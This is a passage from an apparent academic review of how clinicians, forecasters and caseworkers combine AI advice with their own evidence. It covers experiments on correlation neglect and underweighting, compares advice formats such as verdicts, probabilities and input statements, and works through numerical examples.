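The most detailed evidence comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026; first appeared in 2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Alongside the X-ray, the radiologists sometimes saw the patient's clinical history, sometimes an AI's probabilities for several abnormalities, and sometimes both. The AI, CheXpert, used only the X-ray, so its evidence overlapped with what radiologists could see in the image, while the clinical history was their private information.

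Most of the radiologists (159) read different patients in each of the four experimental conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

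The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On a standard measure of accuracy, it had a 0.85 probability of rating a random patient with the abnormality above a random patient without it. Optimally combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own reading would have raised this probability to 0.88.

Seeing the AI's predictions nonetheless did not reduce the radiologists' average error, even though it narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The predictions had no average effect because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. They helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who used the information optimally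 would not do worse in any of these groups.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists revised their beliefs. It works with log odds, the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

log odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without AI).

An optimal user has b = d = 1 and counts only the AI evidence that her own reading does not already account for. In the best-fitting version, radiologists instead treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own reading, with a weight of b = 0.26 on the AI's evidence and d = 0.88 on their own. So the radiologists apparently erred both by overlooking the overlap and by giving the AI's evidence much less weight than their own.

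These estimates imply that radiologists will sometimes revise their probabilities away from the AI's. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, a radiologist puts the probability at 50% for one patient, and the AI says 40%. The AI's figure is above the base rate, so on its own it is evidence for the abnormality and multiplies the odds by 6. Given the estimated weight, the radiologist would move from 50% to about 61%. But the AI may have given 40% only because of a shadow on the image that she has already taken into account. In the data, radiologists' probabilities rose on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, where optimal updating would have lowered them.

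Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by the revision a person would make if she assumed the AI was independent, and compared that revision with the correct one. Negative numbers in the table mean that error fell.

| Revision if the AI were independent | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change with optimal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than it should be | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
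| Right direction, too large | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Error increased for the readings in the last row, which is the strongest sign that the radiologists counted shared evidence twice. Underweighting the AI cannot explain this increase, because a person who only underweights advice always moves towards the better answer, but too little.

Given this behaviour, showing a radiologist the AI's prediction was rarely the best way to divide the work. For one abnormality, Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction to calculate whether the AI, a radiologist, or both should read each case. Even when missing a case was very harmful, radiologists were needed for only about half of the patients, and for most of those they did better without the AI. If they had combined the evidence optimally, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist who could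 see the AI's prediction.

The experiment tested only one format, a probability computed from an image that the radiologist also had. It supports the part of the theory in which shared evidence makes advice harmful, but it did not test whether a report of new evidence would have done better. The radiologists also had little time to learn about this particular AI, since they saw 50 example cases before they began and got no feedback on whether the AI was right. Of the radiologists, 48% improved with the AI. According to *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, those with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

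### Is it correlation neglect?

People may respond to AI advice in ways that fit neither mistake. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. In each of 160 rounds, participants estimated the probability, saw an AI recommendation of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then revise their estimate.

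Recommendations that agreed with a participant had little effect. When participants already put the probability at 62% or more, a recommendation of "over 21" did not noticeably raise it on average. The largest revisions came when the AI contradicted a confident judgement. If people were double counting shared evidence, agreement should have made them overconfident. Two other rules predicted the revisions better than the model Agarwal and colleagues used. In one, people move part of the way to the nearest belief that fits the recommendation, and don't move if their belief already fits.

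This result means that a designer cannot assume people neglect correlation with every advice format. It doesn't overturn the radiology result, because the participants here saw a two-way recommendation with no indication of its strength, while the radiologists saw probabilities, and a model can fit one format and fail on the other. A person who ignores agreement avoids double counting but also misses the support that independent agreement would give.

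The evidence for underweighting is more consistent, and it extends beyond AI. In the experiments in *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026), participants drew coloured balls from an urn and gave a partner's draws 41% less weight than their own. They did this even when they sat beside the partner and watched the draws, so distrust of the partner's reports cannot be the reason.

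*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the overlap model to yes-or-no decisions and allows for both mistakes. One parameter measures how much of the overlap a person notices, from none to all. The other, β, is the weight she gives the AI's evidence divided by the weight she should give it, given the overlap she perceives. If she notices none of the overlap, a more capable AI can lower her accuracy only when λ exceeds 1 − β/2. This threshold is 0.5 when β is 1, as in the squared-error model, and 0.85 when β is 0.3.

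Underweighting an AI's verdict can protect people from double counting. In the severity example, an AI with a precision of 0.2 raised the neglectful clinician's error from 0.500 to 0.504. If she gave its verdict 30% of the weight that its precision seems to deserve, her error would fall to 0.493. As the AI improves, underweighting its verdict this much does more harm than good. At a precision of 1.5, her error is 0.446 at 30% of that weight, compared with 0.433 at full weight and 0.429 at the best weight, about 73%. Persuading people to trust an AI more could therefore reduce their errors if the AI is strong, but increase them if it is weak and mostly repeats what they know.

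Kong and colleagues estimated both parameters from ChatBench, a data set in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI only 28.5% of the proper weight. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people who used it. Correcting people's trust would have recovered about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. The data confirm the underweighting but provide little evidence about correlation neglect, because the overlap was too small to show clearly whether people noticed it.

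The weight that decision-makers give AI advice can change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned when to rely on the AI, or they may have begun to defer to it. Patient mortality did not change, which fits either explanation.

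### Adjusting a forecast for private information

Some people average their own judgement with the AI's, using the same weights whether or not they know something the AI doesn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this naive advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

A shop manager might be forecasting sales of two products, with an algorithm that predicts 100 units for each. Her own forecasts would be 90 for the first and 130 for the second, which is 90 plus the 40 she knows a promotion will add. If the algorithm is better than she is at everything except the promotion, the best forecasts are 100 and 140. Averaging her forecasts with the algorithm's gives 95 and 115. This moves her away from the algorithm on the first product, where she knows nothing extra, and keeps her too close to it on the second. A different fixed weight would reduce one of these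 errors and increase the other.

Her own forecast mixes private information with her reading of the sales history, which the algorithm has already used. The AI's full verdict had the same problem in the severity example, where it mixed new cues with old ones. The same remedy can work with the roles reversed. The AI lacks only one of the clinician's ten cues. If she adds just that cue to its verdict, the total precision is 1 + 1.5 + 0.1 = 2.6 and her expected error is 0.385, the same as with the new-evidence report. To do this, she would have to know which of her cues the AI had not used.

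Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this kind of behaviour online by asking people to forecast demand for 20 products while they could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to use a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which features the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even though they could not see how it used them. A third experiment cut the error by 34% by steering participants away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information.

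These experiments come closer to testing a remedy for shared evidence than the radiology study does, but they used online participants and a forecasting task in which the private information was easy to identify. A radiologist would find it harder to identify which part of her impression the AI had missed.

An organisation can also leave the final calculation to the algorithm. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information only they have, instead of asking for their own forecast. They prove that, when human judgements contain random error, the algorithm predicts more accurately using the adjustment than using the full forecast. The manager would report "+40" for the second product and nothing for the first, so her weaker reading of the sales history would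 not affect the forecast.

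## What common advice formats add to a human's own evidence

When a shop manager reports only "+40", the algorithm combines the manager's evidence with its own. A clinician who receives AI advice usually has to combine the evidence herself, so she needs to know what the AI's evidence indicates about the patient and how it relates to her own. Common advice formats differ in how much they reveal about these two things.

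| Format | What it reveals about the state | What it reveals about its relation to H | When it complements or substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Which side of a threshold the AI's evidence falls on | Usually nothing | Substitute if she has seen the same evidence; complement if only agreement justifies acting |
| Probability | Direction and strength of the AI's evidence | Usually nothing | As for a verdict, but never worth less to an optimal user than a verdict computed from it |
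| Feature explanation | Little beyond the probability | Which inputs moved the prediction | Complement if she can recognise her own evidence among them |
| List of evidence or diagnoses | Separate findings or possibilities | Which items are new to her | Substitute where she already has the items; complement if new ones change how she reads her own |
| Warning about case type | Often nothing | How reliable her own evidence is in this case | Complement |
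| Statement of inputs | Nothing | Whether the AI used evidence she has | Complement, but only alongside the AI's conclusion |

### Recommendations designed around what the human knows

Developers usually design recommendations to be right as often as possible, assuming people simply follow them. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested a different approach in an online hiring game. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 fictional applicants, 18 of whom were good. They knew which role each person had applied for, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. A chart showed participants how role and type together determined who was good.

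The "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring everyone except type A, which is the most accurate rule possible without information about the role. The "complementary" algorithm ignored engineers, because participants would hire them anyway. It also recommended against type E, because most type E applicants who were not engineers were bad. Three of the five type E applicants were good, but two of those three were engineers.

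The design of the game fixes the best accuracy anyone could reach with each recommendation, which can be compared with what participants achieved.

| Recommendation | Best possible alone | Best possible with the role | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 76% | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76% | 84% | 76.2% |
| Complementary | 72% | 92% | 81.6% |

The complementary recommendation has no standalone value. Half of the applicants it advises against are good, so someone with no other information could do as well by hiring everyone. For someone who knows the role, it perfectly separates good sales applicants from bad ones. Its marginal value is 16 percentage points, twice that of the predictive recommendation, and participants also did better with it than with the predictive recommendation.

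A more informative algorithm, which gave no recommendation for types B and C, would have let an ideal user make only one mistake in 25. But participants got 80.1% right with it, about the same as with the simpler complementary algorithm. More than a third of the participants who received recommendations failed a question about how their algorithm worked, and the differences between algorithms were clearer among those who passed.

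McLaughlin and Spiess could design the complementary algorithm because they knew how role and type combined. A hospital would have to work from its clinicians' past decisions, and for that situation McLaughlin and Spiess propose a rule based on clinicians' past mistakes. For each kind of patient the algorithm can recognise, it recommends treatment if the patients whom clinicians left untreated would on average have gained from it, and recommends against treatment if the patients they treated would on average have done better without it. Otherwise it gives no recommendation.

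The reasoning behind the rule is that a recommendation changes a decision only when the person would otherwise have chosen differently and follows it. The rule has the best worst-case result if people are at least as likely to follow advice when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right, and if their own decisions get no worse.

That guarantee is cautious, and relying on it in the hiring game would have missed the best design. Among type E applicants, 53% of those whom participants rejected without advice were good, and 36% of those they hired were bad, so the rule would recommend hiring type E. It would switch to the better recommendation only if the designer assumed that people were about four times as likely to follow advice when they would otherwise be wrong. Records of unaided decisions cannot be used to test that assumption, and they usually lack the outcome of the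 action the clinician did not take.

### Probabilities and aligned confidence

A probability gives a clinician at least as much information as any verdict computed from it, but she may find it hard to combine with her own judgement. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers sources whose probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that 70% of the cases given a 70% chance of disease have the disease. It proves that a fixed rule for combining several sources' probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes be less accurate than the worst source, unless the rule almost always follows the same source.

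A calibrated probability is an average over everything the clinician might know, so it can be wrong once her own evidence is taken into account. In the earlier example with two blood markers, the AI reports a calibrated probability of condition A of 54.5% when its marker is high and 44.4% when it is normal. But among patients whose other marker, which the clinician measures, is high, only 40% of those given the higher figure have condition A, compared with 66.7% of those given the lower one, so for these patients she should be readier to diagnose A when the AI reports the lower probability.

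Few people would discover such a rule. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue that a reasonable person becomes more willing to treat when either her own confidence or the AI's rises. They prove that this can keep her from making the best decisions even when the AI is perfectly calibrated. In the marker example, rules that follow this pattern are right at most 65% of the time, while the best rule is right 70% of the time.

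One remedy is *alignment*. The AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with the clinician's if the actual probability of disease never falls when either or both confidences rise. Some best rule then favours treatment more as either confidence rises. If alignment fails by at most α, some rule of this kind is still close to the best, and it loses at most 2.5α when the payoff is accuracy. This bound can be loose. In the marker example, α is 0.267, so the bound allows a loss of 0.67, but the actual loss is 0.05.

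A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the clinician's own confidence. The AI then needs her confidence as an input before it reports. If two markers are high, it would report 40%, a figure that already combines the evidence for her.

Alignment makes advice easier to use, but it does not measure how much the advice adds. For example, an AI that gives every patient the same probability is perfectly aligned but adds nothing to the human's evidence. Two yes-or-no signals can be complements in every decision only if one can reverse the meaning of the other, and alignment rules out such reversals. Alignment is therefore a sensible goal for how an AI reports its conclusions, but a poor basis for choosing between sources of evidence.

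In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the idea with 703 people playing a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The participant then saw a calibrated AI probability and could change the guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. In the well-aligned groups, participants who started with the worse guess were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch than those in the poorly aligned group.

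Those groups differed in private information as well as alignment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format. A cleaner test kept the biased cards and adjusted only the AI's reports. The adjustment cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but raised the share of best final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for a gain was weak among participants whose first guess was the worse one.

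Alignment might help more with long experience. Suppose a clinician has four levels of confidence and the AI reports whole percentages. Without alignment, she has to learn the best decision for about 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, she has to learn only four cut-offs, the AI confidence above which she should treat at each level of her own. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, calculate that with m levels of human confidence, n levels of AI confidence and T cases, the payoff lost while learning can grow at least as fast as √(mnT) without alignment. With perfect alignment, a simple learning algorithm can keep the growth to about √(mT log T), however many confidence levels the AI uses.

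The result assumes that the learner finds out the truth after every case, whatever the decision. In data from two earlier experiments, a learning algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that did not, even though alignment was imperfect. People may not learn this way.

All this work uses the clinician's confidence from before she saw the advice. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the confidence the AI displays. Most of the people whose self-assessment got worse had become more overconfident, and they then adopted the AI's correct predictions less often. A system that adjusts its reports to a clinician's confidence should therefore record that confidence before showing her any advice.

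### How much of a probability to show

Designers can also replace a probability with a few broad levels, or show it only in some cases. There are too many designs to test each one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) instead proposes measuring a single curve, V(x), the share of cases people classify correctly when the AI reports a calibrated probability x.

They call this curve a sufficient statistic because, under their central assumption, a designer needs to know nothing else about how people behave. The assumption is that a message affects a person's accuracy only through the probability it would give someone with no other information. A message that covers several probabilities then has the same effect as reporting their average, so a designer can use the curve to predict how accurate people would be with any coarser format. This works even if people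 use the advice badly, because V already includes their mistakes.

The researchers estimated the curve by having 1,501 people use probabilities from GPT-4o to judge whether statements were true. They then used the curve to predict accuracy under several designs and tested those designs on new participants.

| Design | Accuracy expected from the first stage | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
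| People decide, no AI information | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide, three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide, full probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The three-level signal gave participants average probabilities of 24%, 57% or 81%. It did as well as the full probability because the measured curve is close to three straight segments, and merging messages that lie on the same segment does not change average accuracy.

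Participants did worse than the AI alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, so letting the AI decide those cases improved the results. Showing people the probability in the uncertain cases added almost nothing. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the experiment with 227 radiologists, suggests that the AI should read the cases it is confident about and clinicians should see its advice on the others only when they are unsure.

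The central assumption holds for an optimal user whose evidence is conditionally independent of the AI's. Only the odds implied by the AI's message then matter, because multiplying them by the strength of her own evidence gives the odds of disease. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky acknowledge that the assumption typically fails when the two sets of evidence are dependent. In their example, a person has exactly the same evidence as the AI. If the AI reports 50% because the evidence is uninformative, she will be right half the time. A message that pools cases where the evidence proves the answer is yes with equally many where it proves the answer is no also implies 50%, but she already knows the answer in each case and is always right.

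Human and AI assessments were only weakly dependent in the experiment, with a correlation of 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Even so, people without AI information did slightly better than the curve predicted, probably because the statements GPT-4o was confident about were also easier for people. The predictions could be much further off for a radiologist and an AI that read the same X-ray.

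The assumption matters even more when the AI changes. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky use the same curve to estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, without recruiting new participants. They predict that people would still decide a substantial share of cases, but that the best collaboration would hardly improve on full automation. This estimate assumes that the new model's evidence is related to people's own knowledge in the same way as the old model's. In the rare-disease example, the two AIs' reported probabilities have the same distribution, so the method would predict the same benefit from both, although the one that copies the clinician's notes adds nothing.

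### Warnings, input statements and explanations

The atypical-case flag can raise the clinician's accuracy from 69% to 87%, even though it leaves the probability of disease at 50% for an outsider. Accuracy therefore depends on more than the probability that a message gives an outsider.

A single confidence scale cannot convey a warning that the clinician's finding is probably wrong, because the warning shifts the probability of disease in a direction that depends on the finding. Here, it lowers the probability from 90% to 20% after a positive finding and raises it from 10% to 80% after a negative one. The display has to show what the warning means for the clinician's own finding, for example that findings like hers are usually wrong in this type of case.

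A statement of which inputs the AI used can also be valuable, even if it does not itself indicate whether the patient is ill. Suppose half of patients are ill, and the clinician's test is right for 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. The AI's verdict is just as accurate. For half of patients, chosen at random, it repeats her test result, and for the other half it comes from an independent reading. Treatment has a payoff of 1 if the patient is ill and −9 if not, so it is worthwhile only above a 90% probability of illness. Out of 1,000 patients, the following numbers have both a positive test and a positive verdict.

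| What the clinician knows about the AI's inputs | Ill | Healthy | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 360 | 60 | 85.7% |
| The AI repeated her test | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| The AI did not use her test | 160 | 10 | 94.1% |

Without the statement, she should never treat, because even two positive results leave the probability of illness below 90%. With it, she can treat the 170 patients whose two positive results are independent. Her payoff is 160 − 90 = 70, or 0.07 per patient. The statement is worth nothing to someone without the test, because a positive verdict means an 80% probability of illness whatever its source. It is also worth nothing to a clinician who has her test but not the verdict.

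The statement can prevent treatment as well as justify it. If the loss from treating a healthy patient is 5 instead of 9, the treatment threshold falls to 83.3%, and a clinician without the statement should treat all 420 patients with two positive results, for a payoff of 60. With the statement, she should not treat the 250 whose second positive result only repeats the first. Her payoff rises to 110, so the statement is worth 0.05 per patient. At a threshold of 50%, the statement would not change her decision. It also makes no difference when the test and the verdict disagree, because she can then tell that the AI did not repeat her test.

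People who neglect correlation have more to gain from an input statement. If the clinician always assumes the verdict is independent, she treats all 420 patients at the original cost of 9 and loses 180, or 0.18 per patient. An input statement that she understood would improve her result by 0.25. In the forecasting experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, a list of the algorithm's inputs cut errors by a quarter, which suggests that people can use such information at least in simple tasks.

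Feature explanations divide the AI's prediction among its inputs, showing how much each one mattered, which input statements do not. Suppose the AI reports a 94.1% probability of illness because the clinician's test and a laboratory result are both positive, each multiplying the odds by four. An explanation would show her that half of this evidence comes from her own test. If she did not know this and counted her test again, she would arrive at 98.5%.

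Explanations are less useful if they mostly draw attention to evidence the clinician has already considered. Guo and colleagues developed a type of explanation, ILIV-SHAP, that highlights what the AI's prediction adds to human judgement. Clinicians may also take a plausible explanation as a further reason to believe the AI. Amin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations did not appear to reduce overreliance and in some cases may have increased it.

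### Lists of evidence and diagnoses

When an AI lists its findings, the clinician can check which ones she already has, but she wouldn't need to if it reported only new evidence. A list of possible diagnoses gives her the AI's conclusions instead of its evidence. It helps mainly by including a diagnosis she had not considered, and it adds little if she would have written the same list.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 62.3% of simulated consultations without AI and 74.6% with it, after statistical adjustment. Evidence from routine care is harder to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports that clinicians in 102,059 virtual consultations chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time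 and its top suggestion 60.9% of the time. These figures measure agreement after the clinicians had seen the list, so they do not show how often the list changed a diagnosis or how often a change was correct.

A verdict can produce a gain of similar size. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections from images, with verdicts that the researchers had written. Accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. But the verdicts were right for 18 of the 21 images, so always following them would have given 86% accuracy. The gap in accuracy between images with correct and incorrect verdicts also widened. These studies differed in task and AI accuracy, so their results don't show whether lists or verdicts help more.

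### Showing where the AI and the clinician agree

Some interfaces compare the AI's conclusion with the clinician's own. When there are only two possible diagnoses, telling her whether the AI agrees gives her the same information as its verdict, because she knows what she concluded. The message may be useless to anyone who doesn't know her conclusion. In the atypical-case example, the AI's verdict agrees with the clinician's finding for 59.5% of patients with the disease and 59.5% of those without it. The agreement message is therefore worth nothing alone and 0.06 with the finding, which makes it a complement. The verdict is a substitute, but it is worth the same 0.06 to her. A complement is not always the better choice, since a format can be a complement simply because it is useless to people who lack the finding.

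The meaning of a disagreement between an AI and a radiologist about a mammogram depends on which radiologist is reading it. The counts in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, show how often the AI was right in such disagreements.

| Disagreement | AI right, consultants | AI right, junior residents |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55% | 67% |
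| AI positive, reader negative | 67% | 73% |
| AI negative, reader positive | 20% | 37% |

A consultant who sees no cancer should take a positive AI result seriously, but one who sees cancer should rarely change her mind because of a negative result. An alert that reports only a disagreement leaves her to work this out. Including the relevant row would show her how much weight to give the AI. The percentages would be different in a population where cancer was more or less common.

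In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a fuller comparison in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on the differences. The AI gave its opinion before the clinician in one version and after the clinician in the other. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. Both versions included the AI's own diagnoses as well as the synthesis, so the trial does not show how much the comparison itself contributed.

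The trial also found that the AI often repeated the clinician's diagnoses when it went second and could see them, even though the researchers had instructed it to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases reported in The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's output in 48% of cases when it went second, compared with 3% when it went first. An interface that then reports agreement is partly showing the clinician her own opinion again. To keep agreement informative, the system can store the AI's assessment before it receives the clinician's diagnoses, and use hers only to write the comparison.

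## How advice changes what the human goes on to find out

The comparisons so far treat the clinician's evidence as already collected. In practice, she often sees the AI's advice before she has finished examining the patient, and the advice affects whether the rest of the examination is worth doing.

### Advice and the value of an examination

Two signals raise or lower each other's value by the same amount, so an advice format gives a clinician more reason to examine the patient if it complements her finding and less if it substitutes for it. The difference is large in the atypical-case example.

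| Advice | Accuracy without examining | Accuracy after examining | Gain from examining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 69% | 19 points |
| Verdict | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Atypical-case flag | 50% | 87% | 37 points |

A rational clinician who has the verdict will skip the examination if it takes any effort, because she would follow the verdict whatever she found. She will also skip it if she knows the verdict will come later.

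Suppose she considers examining a patient as burdensome as losing c correct diagnoses. Without advice, she examines patients when c is below 0.19. With the flag, she examines them at higher values of c, because a finding raises accuracy by 40 percentage points in an unflagged case and by 30 in a flagged one. She examines everyone when c is below 0.30 and only the unflagged patients when c is between 0.30 and 0.40.

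The cost of examining also affects which format is better. The next table gives her accuracy minus the cost of any examination she chooses to do.

| Cost of examining | No advice | Verdict | Atypical-case flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The flag is better only when examining costs less than 0.12. Above that, the verdict is better because it saves the clinician the examination. A hospital that measures v(F|H) with findings already on file would miss this saving and could choose the flag when the verdict would be better for its clinicians.

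Advice can also show her which patients to examine. In the rare-disease example, with the original payoffs, examining all 100,000 patients without advice is worth 20.05, or about 0.0002 per examination. If the AI with independent evidence goes first, she needs to examine only the 1,069 patients it flags, because a suspicious finding in an unflagged patient would not justify treatment. Those examinations are worth 28.45 in total, or about 0.027 each. If each examination cost 0.001, she would examine nobody without the AI and every flagged patient with it. She would lose this benefit if the flags arrived after she had decided whom to examine.

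### When skipping an examination is a loss

Skipping the examination is efficient if the findings are useful only for the decision at hand and the clinician alone bears the expense and effort of it. In the atypical-case example, she loses no accuracy by following the verdict.

A rational clinician can also become less accurate after receiving advice. Suppose her examination is right 80% of the time but reduces her payoff by 0.10, and a conditionally independent AI verdict is right 75% of the time. Without the verdict, she examines the patient. With it, examining would raise her accuracy by only 5 points, which isn't enough to offset the 0.10, so she follows the verdict and is right 75% of the time. Her net payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.75. Whether the hospital benefits depends on what the 0.10 represents. If it is time that she can give to other patients, the hospital may gain. If it is only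 tedium, she is better off but her patients are diagnosed less accurately.

Other people may need the finding too. Suppose a specialist later reviews the record with both the verdict and the atypical-case flag, but cannot repeat the examination because the symptoms have passed. The specialist would be right 87% of the time with the recorded finding and 75% without it. An examination whose burden was equivalent to 5 percentage points of accuracy would be worth doing for the specialist's sake, but the first clinician gains nothing from it and will skip it unless the hospital requires it.

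Clinicians' findings also provide a check on the AI. The verdict and the finding normally differ for 40.5% of patients. If the verdict's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the hospital had begun to admit different patients, they would differ for 46.2%. The hospital could notice this change before it knew any of the true diagnoses, and clinicians would then do better to rely on their own findings, which are right 69% of the time. If everyone has stopped examining patients, nobody sees the change. Examining a random sample of patients before showing the verdict would preserve this check with far fewer examinations.

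### Limited attention

A clinician can examine a patient more or less closely. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt model this choice as *rational inattention*, in which a person can learn whatever she likes about the state, but learning takes mental effort. A correct decision has a payoff of 1. The model measures effort as λ times the mutual information between what she notices and the state, and subtracts it from her payoff. Effort therefore rises with the amount of uncertainty she removes. A high λ represents time pressure or multitasking.

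Her best strategy has two cut-offs, 1/(e^(1/λ) + 1) and e^(1/λ)/(e^(1/λ) + 1). If the probability of disease is already outside them, she chooses the more likely diagnosis without looking at the patient. If it is between them, she looks until the probability reaches one of the cut-offs. When λ is about 0.72, the cut-offs are 20% and 80%, so every patient she looks at gets a diagnosis that is 80% certain.

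The machine's input takes none of her attention. In the main version of the model, one of the machine's results rules out the disease and the other makes it more likely but not certain. The table applies the model to 1,000 patients in each of two clinics. In the first, 10% of patients have the disease, and the machine clears 800 patients and leaves 200 with a 50% probability of disease. In the second, 45% have it, and the machine clears 500 and leaves 500 with a 90% probability.

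| Clinic | Patients she looks at | Correct diagnoses | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% ill, no machine | 0 | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% ill, with machine | 200 | 960 | 20 | 20 |
| 45% ill, no machine | 1,000 | 800 | 117 | 83 |
| 45% ill, with machine | 0 | 950 | 0 | 50 |

In the first clinic, the disease is too rare for a busy clinician to look for without help. The machine picks out 200 patients worth her attention, so she works harder, finds most of the cases and raises some false alarms she would not have raised before. In the second clinic, she has nothing left worth checking after she sees the machine's advice.

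Boyacı and colleagues prove more generally that machine input never lowers overall accuracy but can increase false positives, and that it increases effort when the disease is fairly rare and attention is scarce enough. If the clinician in the first clinic had more time, with cut-offs of 5% and 95%, she would look at all 1,000 patients without the machine, and using it would reduce her total effort by about a fifth. ESMT Berlin (2023), in its account of the research, points out that bringing in AI to save effort looks most tempting when the workload is heavy.

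The extra effort is worthwhile for the clinician in the model, because she chooses it freely and her net payoff still rises. But a manager who had planned on shorter consultations would not get them.

If neither of the machine's possible results is conclusive, the clinician's effort can also rise when the disease is very common. A clinician who starts with a 90% probability that the patient has the disease would normally diagnose it without investigating. A negative result that lowers the probability to 45% gives her a reason to investigate.

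The guarantee about accuracy depends on how the model treats the effort of attention. In the model, the clinician can give a case any amount of attention and always stops at the same level of certainty, so free advice shortens her search without lowering her standard. The clinician with the 80% examination, however, had to choose between a full examination and none, and her accuracy fell. The model contains no data on how people search, so it cannot show which case is closer to real work.

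### Child protection workers with a risk score

The most direct field evidence comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county, covering 4,681 children whom callers had reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five workers decide which families to investigate, and choose about 30%. For a random half of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care within two years.

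The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency, which workers could already look up. It did not use the caller's current allegation, which the team had just heard. The workers knew this, so they were well placed to tell their own evidence from the algorithm's. They mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Those notes are rare evidence of what people attend to after seeing advice. With the score available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention family structure, such as siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The discussions did not get longer. Grimon and Mills conclude that, with the score, workers no longer had to piece together the family's history and could consider the new allegation in light of it.

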